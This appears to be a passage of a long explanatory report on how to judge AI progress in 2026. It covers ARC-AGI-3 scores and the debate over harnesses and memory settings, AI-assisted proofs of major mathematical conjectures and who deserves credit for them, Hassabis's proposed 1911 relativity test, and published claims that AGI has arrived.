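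Counting actions favours machines in one respect, because it ignores how long the player thinks, and a model can write pages of reasoning before each move. *ARC-AGI-3* acknowledges that time, computing and risk are also resources, and calls its decision to reduce them all to a count of actions "opinionated".

### The case against harnesses

At the launch, the foundation said its official leaderboard would cover only general-purpose models that nobody had specially prepared for ARC-AGI-3. It wanted to exclude two kinds of preparation. The first is building or tuning a system on the same games used to test it. To demonstrate the problem, the foundation released a program that scores 100 per cent on every public game by replaying recorded human moves. The second is preparing a system for this style of game in general, either by training it on thousands of imitations or by writing advice about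 such games into its harness.

The foundation's reason matches the source sense of AHI, though it doesn't use the term. It says that the benchmark isn't meant to measure "the amount of human intelligence that went into designing" a special system, and that human test-takers get no strategy briefing, so a model shouldn't either. The foundation keeps a separate community leaderboard for harnesses, which it regards as useful engineering, but it doesn't check the scores and warns people not to read them as progress towards AGI.

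Its main evidence comes from a team at Duke University. The foundation had asked researchers to build harnesses using three public games, without access to the rest. Each frame is a grid of more than 4,000 cells, so a record of every frame quickly fills the space a model has for text. The Duke harness let the model write and run short programs to search its history for the parts it needed. With this harness, the model finished all three games in about as many actions as people take.

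The foundation then tried the harness on the other public games, using Claude Opus 4.6. In a variant of a game called TR87, the model scored 0 per cent without the harness and 97.1 per cent with it. In BP35, it scored 0 per cent with or without it. The foundation concluded that models can read the games, since otherwise no harness could have helped them, and that success with a hand-built harness doesn't carry over to games its builders haven't seen.

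The evidence for the first conclusion is strong. The evidence for the second is weaker than it looks, because the Duke team had not built the harness for TR87 either. The Decoder described the 97.1 per cent as a score on a "known" environment, but the researchers worked with three other games, ls20, ft09 and vc33. The harness therefore carried over very well to one unfamiliar game and not at all to another. This shows that harnesses transfer unreliably, but not that people supplied the solution to TR87, which is unlikely because the harness is a tool for searching one's own notes.

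The Duke harness is closer to a notebook than to a list of strategies for particular games. Some recent harnesses are harder to classify because the model builds parts of them itself. Karten's *Continual Harness* describes a system that starts with no hand-made tools, then stores memories, writes reusable skills and revises its own instructions as it plays.

### From below 1 per cent to 30

At the launch, the best models could hardly play. In the April version of the results, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.5 per cent, Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.4, GPT-5.4 0.2 and Grok 4.20 0.1. In the March version, Gemini was first at 0.37 per cent and Grok scored zero. An agent that finished only the tutorial of a five-level game, as efficiently as the baseline, would score 6.7 per cent on that game, so these models usually either failed the tutorial or used far more actions than the baseline to finish it.

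The foundation studied 160 recorded runs of two newer models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, to find out why they scored just 0.43 and 0.18 per cent on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes how the testers wrote down a winning strategy for each game and had AI coding agents compare it with the models' recorded reasoning. According to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*, the most common failure was that models noticed what single actions did but couldn't combine these observations into an understanding of the game. In the game cd82, Opus 4.7 had worked out by its sixth move that one key rotated the container and another poured paint, but it never realised that it had to line up the bucket before pouring.

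The models also mistook the new games for old ones. GPT-5.5 guessed that ls20, a game about combinations of keys, was the arcade game Breakout, and wasted its moves on a paddle and ball that weren't there. Here, what the models had learned from people hurt their play, because it led them to a familiar answer before they had looked properly at the game.

Scores began to climb in July, when GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.78 per cent on the 9th and Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16 per cent two weeks later. The foundation attributed Opus 5's lead to stronger logical reasoning. It said the model had translated games into algebra and worked out equations for reflections, which the foundation had not seen a model do before.

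The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* raises the possibility that Anthropic trained Opus 5 on games like those in ARC-AGI-3, since the test's format was public before the company developed the model. Guanghan Ning, who keeps a private benchmark of puzzle games called Witness, found that Opus 5 improved on its predecessor, Opus 4.8, by far less on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before making a move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on games of this type, but his test can't show what data Anthropic used.

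Meanwhile, a harness called Schema scored about 99 per cent on the public games, according to its developers. Strands Agents' developers, who make a toolkit for building AI agents, reported 99.95 per cent and described Schema as a specialised harness. Across the 25 games, their agent kept its history in a file and wrote 734 small programs to search it. The exact figures deserve little weight, because a recording of human moves scores 100 on the same games. Still, they showed that models of that period could do far more than the official scores suggested.

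### Two settings and an argument

On 29 July OpenAI published an objection to its low score on ARC-AGI-3. The foundation's test had kept the model's written replies from one move to the next but not its private reasoning. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that scores tripled when the company ran GPT-5.6 Sol through its own programming interface (API) with two settings turned on. "Retained reasoning" keeps the model's private reasoning between moves, and "compaction" summarises older material instead of cutting it off when the record gets too long.

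With these settings, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3 per cent, against 7.8 per cent on the leaderboard. OpenAI's title refers to a tripling, but this is nearly a fivefold rise, so the two figures probably don't come from the same games or runs. In the company's example, the game cd82, no leading model had got past the first level in the official test, but GPT-5.6 Sol finished all six levels with the settings on.

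In a reply that appears in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet said that tests may use general settings that every customer can use and that nobody developed for ARC-AGI-3. Harnesses that people design for the benchmark, or that contain knowledge of its format, are still not allowed. He admitted that testing companies' models under different settings creates "a potential parity issue", but thought it acceptable if the foundation clearly reports the settings and the cost.

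This seems the right place to draw the line, and it is better than the April rule of no harness at all. Some software always has to determine what a model remembers between moves, and a person playing cd82 remembers their reasoning from one move to the next. But developers can easily turn an idea that helps with one benchmark into a general setting, which would then qualify under Chollet's rule.

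### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7 per cent on the semi-private games with the "standard harness", in which it carries forward only the notes it selects. With the "provider adapter", it scored 99.9 per cent. It used fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of the levels.

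The provider adapter works much like OpenAI's two settings from July. With each new request, it gives the model its earlier reasoning in a form that only the provider can read, and it condenses long histories. The model can then build on its earlier thinking instead of reconstructing it from notes, as it must in the standard harness. The published description includes nothing specific to these games, such as hints, rules or strategies. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* likewise says in a footnote that the two settings don't specifically target ARC-AGI-3.

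Astra's results at different levels of reasoning effort, which control how much a model thinks before it acts, show how large an effect the adapter has:

| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, provider adapter | Approximate cost, standard harness | Approximate cost, provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
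| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |

More reasoning usually made a run cheaper because Astra needed fewer moves, but the 99.9 per cent run still cost about $340 for each of the 55 games. The foundation's human testers played about nine games a session and cost less than $21 a game. Astra therefore matched people in the number of actions it needed to learn a game, but at a far higher cost.

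### The missing 37 points

The gap between Astra's 62.7 per cent in the standard harness and its 99.9 per cent in the adapter may be due to OpenAI's software, as Constantin (2026) argues in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*. The strongest evidence is that Astra scored 96.7 per cent in the adapter with reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points more than it scored at maximum effort in the standard harness. Constantin also points out that many reports compared Astra's 99.9 per cent in the adapter with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent in the standard harness.

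That criticism of the comparison is correct. With the standard harness for both models, scores rose from 7.8 to 62.7 per cent. With the adapter or similar settings, they rose from 38.3 to 99.9 per cent, if OpenAI's July figure is comparable. Either is a huge improvement in two months, and much of it must be due to the new model, because the setup stayed roughly the same.

On the other reading, the adapter removes a handicap. Suppose a chess player had to leave the room after every move and could remember the game only through a note to themselves. The player would do better if allowed to stay, but the moves would still be their own.

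The second reading is more convincing on the question of whose intelligence the score reflects. The memory setting contains nothing about games, so a person can't have used it to supply the solution to an unseen one. OpenAI's engineers deserve credit for a good way of keeping track of long tasks, but Astra uses the same kind of memory for any long task. In the comparison with the electrician's apprentice, the memory is closer to a toolbox the apprentice owns than to a foreman giving answers by phone.

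The first reading is better, though, in recognising that the score of 99.9 per cent describes the model together with OpenAI's memory system, so it is incomplete to quote it as a fact about the model alone. The foundation now publishes both scores with labels, which is a fair solution.

Neither reading deals with training. Chollet's rule covers what surrounds the model during the test, but a developer can also train the model on thousands of imitation games beforehand, so that it needs no special harness. The 96.7 per cent at "none" is somewhat consistent with such practice, since a model that hardly needs to think about a new game may have played many like it. It is also consistent with the innocent explanation that Astra does its thinking in the notes and replies it writes while playing. OpenAI has not published enough about Astra's training for outsiders to tell which explanation is right.

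Some facts count against the idea that practice explains everything. The games in the private sets differ from the public ones by design, and Astra had to play them without instructions. The foundation reports that Astra turned each game into a compact set of logical rules and invented its own shorthand for tracking what was happening and planning moves. Opus 4.7 had missed this step in cd82. Even if a model learned this habit from practice, the habit would still be useful in games it had never practised.

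### Results since September

Other companies soon caught up. This table compares several models' scores, combining ARC Prize's official list with the standard-harness scores that Faisal gives. The official list doesn't include the harness used for each score, but the high scores match the adapter results wherever both are known.

| Model | Date of official score | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
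|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% (harness not stated) |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

The ranking depends on the harness. Claude Fable 5.2 leads with the standard one and GPT-6.2 Astra leads with the adapter. This may be because Fable 5.2 writes better notes to itself, so its score drops less when it has only those notes to work from. The gap between a model's scores with the two harnesses is about 16 points for Fable 5.2 and almost 48 for Gemini 4 Argon, so the harness doesn't affect every model equally.

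Smaller and cheaper models are still far behind. Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 2.82 per cent in October, Meta's Muse Spark Open 0.42 per cent, and a DeepSeek model 5.81 per cent. Muse Spark Open scored 89 per cent on ARC-AGI-1, so doing well on the puzzles is not enough to do well on the games.

Purpose-built systems have also improved in the foundation's contest, whose results came out on 4 December. The winner on ARC-AGI-3, from Tufa Labs, scored 72.56 per cent without internet access. The foundation keeps such systems off its official leaderboard because people designed them for the games, but the contest requires winners to publish their methods so that others can build on them. Fox and colleagues, from the Duke team, won first place in the paper track for a method that gives a model a complete history of what it saw and did and lets it search that record with code.

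It took about five years for a model to do well on ARC-AGI-1, less than a year for ARC-AGI-2, and a little over five months for ARC-AGI-3. The shrinking intervals could mean that models are becoming better at learning new things, or that developers are getting quicker at preparing models for whatever the foundation publishes. Both are probably true, and the scores alone aren't enough to separate their effects.

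The ARC Prize Foundation said from the start that a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 would not prove that a system was AGI. It calls Astra a step change but is "not claiming that it is AGI", although others made that claim. Its reason is that the games are small closed worlds with fixed rules and a definite way to win, unlike most of life. A doctor or a shopkeeper, for example, often has to decide what counts as success.

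The foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in the first three months of 2027. According to Faisal, it will test whether a system can come up with new ideas rather than apply known ones. That will be harder to score than a game, because somebody has to judge whether an idea is new and whether most of it came from the person who set the problem.

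## How much of AI's research work comes from the people guiding it?

Mathematicians have had to make this kind of judgement since spring 2026, when AI systems began solving problems that had been open for decades. In one respect an unsolved problem is a better test than a game, because developers can't have given the model an answer that nobody knew. But people can still choose the problem, suggest an approach, do some of the steps or check the result, and how much of this they did varied widely across three of the year's best-known cases.

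### The unit distance conjecture

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. A straight row of points gives *n* − 1 pairs. A suitably scaled square grid gives more, though its advantage grows extremely slowly. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model found an infinite family of arrangements that do much better. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that the number of pairs can exceed *n* to the power 1.014. The gain is tiny unless *n* is enormous, but the conjecture was about what happens as *n* grows without limit.

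Erdős posed the problem and OpenAI's staff gave it to the model, but there is no sign that anyone suggested a method. Alberto writes in *The Month AI Conquered Math* that the result came from OpenAI's usual evaluation of the model, and quotes a description of it as the first prominent open problem "solved autonomously by AI". Nine outside mathematicians checked the proof.

Even stating a question can take skill. Erdős left some of his problems vague, and Thomas Bloom, who runs a website listing Erdős's problems, had to work out the most sensible version of each vague one, according to Quanta Magazine (2026). The unit distance problem needed no such clarification. Noga Alon of Princeton called it "arguably the best known problem" in its subfield, as Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* reports.

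Outsiders have only OpenAI's word that the model worked alone. But mathematicians learned something from its proof. According to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings*, human researchers adapted the proof's main technique a week later and used it to disprove another major conjecture. The model may have taken the technique from existing work, but in the 80 years mathematicians had spent on the problem, they hadn't thought to apply it there.

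### Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water and air move. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million to anyone who settled whether a smooth flow can break down and reach infinite speed. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that it can, at least when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The work took 88 hours. Kakaes, a journalist at Quanta Magazine, describes 10,000 autonomous AI agents working under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians. The agents could be both autonomous and directed if the mathematicians only chose the problem and divided up the work, but "direction" could also mean steering the agents towards a method.

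A rumour influenced the choice of problem. *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*, a Wall Street Journal story in Hindustan Times, says that OpenAI misread a cryptic post by Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at its rival Anthropic, as a hint that Anthropic had solved one of the Clay Institute's problems. The next day OpenAI set a powerful model to work on a batch of problems, using millions of dollars' worth of computing.

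Knowing that a problem is within reach helps in solving it. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, points out that after OpenAI had shown it was possible, two models already on sale managed at least one of the ten proofs in an ordinary chat window. He thinks the only barrier had often been that nobody had asked a model to try.

OpenAI and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University disagree about who supplied the approach. Buckmaster had been working on the problem with Alpöge. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) reports that Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of their unpublished work, and that OpenAI denies having seen it. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports Buckmaster's allegation that Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI pressed him to drop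 Alpöge as a co-author, which Bubeck called "false and inflammatory".

If Buckmaster is right, people outside OpenAI supplied a good part of the idea and the agents did the work. Even if OpenAI is right, the agents built on what Kakaes calls a long research programme. Without a full record of what OpenAI told the agents, nobody outside the company can say how much of the approach the agents came up with themselves.

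### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how evenly the prime numbers are spread. He had found the proof with an unreleased version of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Alpöge had wanted to solve the problem since childhood and had spent years learning the tools he thought it would need.

According to Hindustan Times, Alpöge started from an argument that Sergei Stepanov used in 1969 to prove a comparable result in an easier setting. Stepanov's argument relies on a technique from calculus that doesn't work for whole numbers. Alpöge says he came up with a replacement that links many transformations together, and Claude calculated that the number of links needed was the square root of the length of the sum under study, or about a thousand for a sum over the numbers up to a million. Alpöge singled out this suggestion as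 the one that would astonish other mathematicians.

From there, Claude's share of the work grew. Alpöge wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", and that he was not yet expert in the parts Claude had worked out. It is hard to credit a person with steps that he can't yet follow. When the proof came out, nobody understood all of it. That differs from a calculator, whose steps are understood by engineers even if the person using it doesn't follow them.

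This account of who did what is Alpöge's own. Hindustan Times notes that he has not published his prompts or computing budget. Anthropic had sold shares to the public for the first time the day before, so Alpöge had a reason to play up Claude's part, as well as the ordinary temptation to play up his own.

Computers did most of the checking. Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a program can verify every step of an argument. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it a day later, after volunteers had confirmed four things:

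- Lean's standard library states the hypothesis correctly, which took experts in number theory to judge.
- Alpöge's code compiles without errors.
- The theorem it proves is exactly the one in the library.
- Several independent checking programs accept the proof.

Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes a separate check at the University of Waterloo, which found that the proof assumes nothing beyond Lean's three standard axioms. Rubinstein ran the check with the help of Claude Code, an AI coding agent, but the verdict comes from checking programs that follow fixed rules rather than from Claude Code. Rubinstein published the scripts so that anyone can repeat the work.

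Other versions soon shortened the proof to 300,000 lines and then 76,000, according to Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?*. Human understanding is catching up more slowly. Rubinstein's 265-page guide, written with help from three AI systems, still assumes thirteen statements without proof.

| | Unit distance (May) | Navier–Stokes (September) | Riemann hypothesis (November) |
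|---|---|---|---|
| Who stated the problem? | Erdős, 1946 | Clay Institute, 2000 | Riemann, 1859 |
| Who set the AI to work on it? | OpenAI staff, as part of an evaluation | OpenAI staff, after a rumour | Alpöge |
| Who supplied the approach? | The model, by OpenAI's account | Disputed; it built on earlier human research | Alpöge at first, then Claude as well |
| Who did the steps? | The model | About 10,000 agents | Claude did much of the work near the end; the full split is unpublished |
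| Who checked the result? | Nine mathematicians | Lean | Lean, which many volunteers ran |

People stated all three problems before any current AI system existed. Beyond that, humans seem to have contributed the smallest share of the approach for unit distance and the largest for Riemann.

### Thousands of problems, mostly one prompt each

A large batch of results produced with little guidance is better evidence of what AI can do by itself than a single famous result, which may owe a lot to exceptional guidance. On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, all from one internal model. The company had posed about 4,000 problems, so the success rate was roughly 9 per cent. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *New Math from OpenAI*, writes that the model usually got a single prompt, which told it to produce a full solution even if the problem was officially open. The "quasi-Riemann" result,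 a partial step towards the Riemann hypothesis, took more than one prompt. Each solution took the equivalent of about three hours' computing.

A mathematician can't steer a model much with one prompt. But Leech, Fraser and Grietzer point out in *On mass-produced math* (2026) that OpenAI published its prompts for only ten of the proofs. OpenAI also has not said which problems the model failed to solve, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026).

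Hidden failures matter less for the source sense of AHI in mathematics than in most fields. Separating good answers from bad ones usually takes human judgement, but a program such as Lean can reject bad proofs without it. This works only when the proof is written in Lean. Leech and colleagues found that 42 per cent of the October results came with a complete certificate. People had to judge the rest, and within days OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired fourteen.

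The model also drew on what mathematicians had written. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer describes one of his favourite tricks, replacing a geometric shape with a different kind of object that is easier to measure. He had used it in a paper with Sabine Braun, and Hannah Alpert later extended that work. The trick and both papers appear in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that Sauer says "could not be farther apart".

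Someone arguing for AHI in the source sense could fairly point to the trick itself, a human idea that the model got from its training text or its reading. But none of the three mathematicians had thought of using it on those two problems. Sauer also says human mathematicians work in much the same way, applying a few tricks repeatedly, and he still called the solutions "deeply creative".

### Does AI mainly find counterexamples?

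A counterexample is a single case that proves a general claim false. If AI's successes were mostly counterexamples, a sceptic could say that people had the ideas and the machines only searched for exceptions, a task that suits computers because they don't tire. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026), posted on the forum LessWrong on 2 December, tested this by ranking open problems by how often papers mention them and counting how many had been solved.

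Of the 100 most-discussed problems, 32 had been solved in the previous six months. That is more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, when at most four were solved in any year. Among the top 300, counterexamples made up about a fifth of AI's results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

The October release fits this pattern. Leech and colleagues count 78 counterexamples among its 372 results, or 21 per cent. The two figures probably overlap, because a December count of AI's results would include many from October. The sceptic's premise is also doubtful, because the unit distance result was a counterexample and contained a technique good enough for people to borrow.

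The count is a weaker measure of how much people contributed. djbinder points out that it includes both problems that AI solved with hardly any help and problems that people solved with a lot of help from AI. Each problem counts as one, so a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would count the same as a proof produced from a single prompt.

### Work that nobody has stated as a theorem

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, got much less favourable results when it tested six models on real tasks from its own work (Hong 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). Staff graded the results by hand against the standard they expect of an employee, and no model met it on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark results. The best result was on an analysis of a data centre, where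 two Claude models did as well as a contractor.

On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

The test reflects one organisation's tasks and standards, and an average of 82 per cent means that much of the work was good. Reusing ideas isn't a serious fault either, as Sauer's remark about mathematicians suggests. The other failings are more revealing. A mathematical problem comes with a stated goal, and a checker can reject a wrong proof, but an analyst at Epoch has to decide which findings matter and notice when a draft isn't good enough. The models were weak at both, so a person still has to make those judgements, even though the same generation of models can prove theorems that no person could.

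Some mathematicians expect AI to show the same weakness in their field once most of the problems people have already stated are solved. Nautilus' *From Solving to “Digesting”*, by a mathematician with 45 years' experience, gives the example of compressed sensing, the mathematics that lets an MRI scanner build an image from far fewer measurements. Its inventors had to ask whether that was possible, and the mathematician thinks today's AI probably would not have asked.

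Nobody has tested this, and there is a small piece of evidence against it. Anthropic has said that earlier in 2026 Claude reached a result about the zeta function, which is central to the Riemann hypothesis, as an unintended by-product of a staff member's request. Claude then recommended that a human number theorist check it. So a model can arrive at a result nobody asked for, although this one was close to the original request.

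### Whose name goes on the paper?

By late November, about half of new mathematics papers disclosed some contribution from AI, according to Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (2026). The Leiden Declaration, which thousands of mathematicians have signed, reserves credit for humans. OpenAI signs its mathematics papers as a company, while Anthropic lists Claude as the author. *The Machines Have Done Their Homework*, by The Random Archivist, describes an example from 23 November, a seventy-page proof of Valiant's conjecture, which is a 1979 problem about the limits of efficient calculation.

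Each practice suits some cases better than others. The Leiden rule works well for the Riemann hypothesis, where Alpöge clearly earned a share of the credit. Under the same rule, the unit distance proof would have either no author or authors who only wrote it up. Listing the model as an author is more accurate there, but a Riemann paper by "Claude" alone would leave out the person who found the starting point. A company signature on the Navier–Stokes paper doesn't show who directed the agents or how, which is what people are arguing about.

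In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any flat map, using a computer to work through more than a thousand cases. Few people thought the computer deserved to be an author, because Appel and Haken had broken the problem into those cases and written down how to test each one. The computer followed their instructions, as a calculator does, but nobody wrote such instructions for the unit distance proof.

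But authorship also means responsibility. An author answers questions, corrects mistakes and explains the work to students, which is a good reason to keep human names on papers, whoever had the ideas. Someone can sign the Leiden Declaration and still believe that a model did most of the thinking, so the signatures are poor evidence for AHI in the source sense.

Martin Bridson, the president of the Clay Institute, said that its rules date from "a pre-AI era" and that it hasn't decided whether to pay the $1 million for the Riemann hypothesis, according to The Week's *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* The article also quotes the mathematician Eugenia Cheng, who compares the proof to flying a helicopter to the top of Everest, an achievement in helicopter technology but not in mountaineering. She accepts that the machine reached a proof, but for her the point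 is the understanding that people gain by working toward one.

### Hassabis's 1911 test

Demis Hassabis has proposed an experiment that would almost entirely remove one human contribution. According to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026), researchers would train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and test whether it could derive general relativity. Albert Einstein completed that theory, which explains gravity as the curving of space and time, in November 1915.

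The date is well chosen because most of the ingredients for general relativity existed by 1911. Einstein had realised in 1907 that a person in free fall doesn't feel gravity. Bernhard Riemann and later mathematicians had worked out the geometry of curved spaces. Astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit shifts by slightly more each century than Newton's theory predicts. In 1911 Einstein calculated how much the Sun bends starlight, but his answer was about half the correct value because he hadn't yet allowed for curved space. Nobody had put the geometry and the physics together.

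Success on the 1911 test would show that the model could form a major new theory rather than repeat one from its training text. The mathematics results of 2026 already show something similar, since nobody had written down those proofs. The 1911 test would go further by requiring the model to weigh incomplete evidence and choose which facts to explain, because physics has no program like Lean that accepts or rejects a theory. Epoch's analysts already do this kind of work on a smaller scale.

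The test would be difficult to run fairly. A scanned book from 1905 may include a modern preface, and one passage about curved spacetime could spoil the experiment. Developers would also have to train the model further, using ratings and checkers made by people who already know the answer. The prompt could also reveal a lot. "Find a theory of gravity in which matter curves space and time" gives the model the main idea, while "explain Mercury's orbit" leaves it most of the work.

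A model's failure on the 1911 test would be hard to interpret. Far less text survives from before 1912 than today's models train on, so a model might fail for lack of training data. It might also propose a sensible theory that turned out to be wrong, as the Finnish physicist Gunnar Nordström did in 1912. Almost every physicist alive in 1911 would have failed too. That doesn't matter under Hassabis's own definition of AGI, which covers the full range of human abilities, including Einstein's. But under Shane Legg's definition, which requires only what people can typically do, a machine could fail the test and still be AGI.

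Success would not prove that the model owed nothing to people either, because it would have learned its physics from human writing, including Einstein's early papers. But Einstein also learned from books, and he got the geometry from his friend Marcel Grossmann in 1912. If a model that had read the same material reached the same equations without Grossmann's help, it would be very hard to argue that the people it learned from had done the thinking.

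## How have claims that AGI has arrived been judged?

In 2026, four academics writing in *Nature* announced that AGI had arrived, as did Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia; Mark Gubrud, who coined the term; and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI. None of them waited for an experiment like Hassabis's. The academics argued their case in the most detail and drew most of the careful criticism.

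### The case in *Nature*

Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks published "Does AI already have human-level intelligence?" in early February. They come from philosophy, machine learning and linguistics, and after discussing the question together for about a year, they concluded that the answer was yes.

They start from a common informal definition of general intelligence, the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. This requires breadth, meaning abilities in areas as different as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and depth, meaning strong performance in each. They set no pass mark because they think any exact threshold would be arbitrary. Instead they reason from clear cases, such as a person, who has general intelligence, and a pocket calculator, which doesn't.

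The argument then turns on how people judge each other. Nobody looks inside a colleague's head to check that they understand something. People infer it from conversation and problem-solving, and Chen and colleagues want the same standard for machines, according to Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, which quotes the commentary at length. Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California, describes the three tiers of evidence they use:

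- **Turing-test level:** basic literacy and adequate conversation. In a 2025 experiment at the same university, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73 per cent of the time, more often than they picked the real people.
- **Expert level:** gold medals at academic olympiads, PhD-level problems in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
- **Superhuman level:** revolutionary scientific discoveries.

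Chen and colleagues think that the models of early 2026 had reached the first two tiers and that AGI doesn't require the third, because so few humans reach it. They add that people credit each other with general intelligence on much weaker evidence.

That last point is the weakest in the argument. Weak evidence is enough for a person because human abilities usually occur together. A language model's abilities don't, so it isn't bias to ask a machine for more evidence. The philosopher Tim Maudlin made a similar point in the comments at Daily Nous. A glance is normally enough to recognise real fruit in a grocery shop, he wrote, but not if you know that many people have been making convincing fakes.

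Chen and colleagues also answer a series of objections, and other commenters at Daily Nous attacked several of the answers.

| Objection | Reply by Chen and colleagues | A critic's response |
|---|---|---|
| Models have no body | Stephen Hawking dealt with the world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, and was no less intelligent for it | Daniel Story: some cognitive tasks that humans do involve movement, so the commentary's own definition includes them |
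| Models have no goals of their own | The Oracle of Delphi, if it answered accurately but only when asked, would still be intelligent | Will Conner: general intelligence plausibly requires forming new goals in new situations, and the commentary hardly argues otherwise |
| Models make things up | People have false memories and biases too | Elisa Freschi: models make kinds of mistakes that people don't |
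| Models need far more data than children | A chess master who took ten years to get there plays as well as one who took a year | Freschi: the gap is so large that a child must be doing something different |

The chess reply matters most because it contradicts Chollet's whole account of intelligence. The reply is correct that the two masters are equally good at chess, but Chollet would call the quick learner more intelligent and would expect that player to do better at a newly invented game. Someone who accepts Chollet's definition could therefore agree with every fact in the commentary and still reject its conclusion.

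The objection closest to AHI in the source sense is that models only recombine patterns from human writing, and so must fail on truly new problems. Critics call such a model a "stochastic parrot". In Johnson's account, Bergen made a partial concession in response, saying that nobody has a detailed explanation of how the models' abilities emerged. The best reply to the objection is the unit distance proof in May, which came after the commentary. It is strong evidence against the prediction that models must fail on new problems, even if the proof reused known techniques.

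Another commenter, the philosopher Kenny Easwaran, pointed to Chen and colleagues' assumption that humans have general intelligence. They set aside the opposite view as coherent but too far from most discussion of AI. Easwaran doubted that Alan Turing, whom they invoke, would have shared their assumption, because Turing's idea of universality was about computation and there is no sign that he extended it to intelligence. LeCun and Hassabis disagree about whether humans have general intelligence. A commentary could leave that question open if it discussed only human-level intelligence, but not if it called that intelligence general. *Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post, goes further and treats human-level intelligence as a tangle of related abilities, so the answer to the question in the commentary's title is yes in one sense and no in another.

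The commentary changed at least one mind. Duraisamy (2026), in *Artificial [jagged/operational] General Intelligence is here*, admits to having been wrong and accepts a qualified version of the claim that AGI has arrived. "Jagged" means that models match experts at some tasks and fail at others, and "operational" means judging them by what they do rather than how they do it. With these qualifications, Duraisamy concedes most of the critics' points about unevenness but keeps the word "general".

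### Huang, Gubrud and the billion-dollar company

In March, on Lex Fridman's podcast, Jensen Huang made his first claim of the year that AGI had arrived. Fridman had offered what he called a ridiculous definition of AGI: a system that could start, grow and run a technology company worth more than a billion dollars (*Transcript for Jensen Huang*). When he asked whether this was 5, 10, 15 or 20 years away, Huang answered, "I think it's now. I think we've achieved AGI."

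Huang's explanation was much more modest than the headlines. He pointed out that Fridman had specified a billion dollars but hadn't said the company must last. An AI agent might make a small app that a few billion people used for 50 cents each, and the company might go out of business soon afterwards. Two billion customers would bring in a billion dollars in sales. Huang then put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at "zero percent".

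So Huang was claiming that a machine could have one lucky hit. Fridman had asked for much more, including finding customers, selling to them and managing a team, and Huang's imaginary app skips most of that. The definition is also a strange test of human-level ability, because almost everyone alive would fail it and a simple program that happened to catch on would pass. Kahn (2026), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'*, contrasted the remark with recent research papers that had concluded the opposite and proposed new ways to measure progress.

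Gubrud also said in spring 2026 that AGI was here. His 1997 definition is at least fairly demanding, since it requires that a machine be able to stand in for a human mind in nearly any industrial or military operation. The models available that spring knew more than any person and worked much faster, which meets much of his definition. But a factory that replaced its shift manager with one of them would have taken a big risk. Gubrud deserves credit for the term, but that gives him no special authority over which machines fit it.

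### "Welcome to the AGI era"

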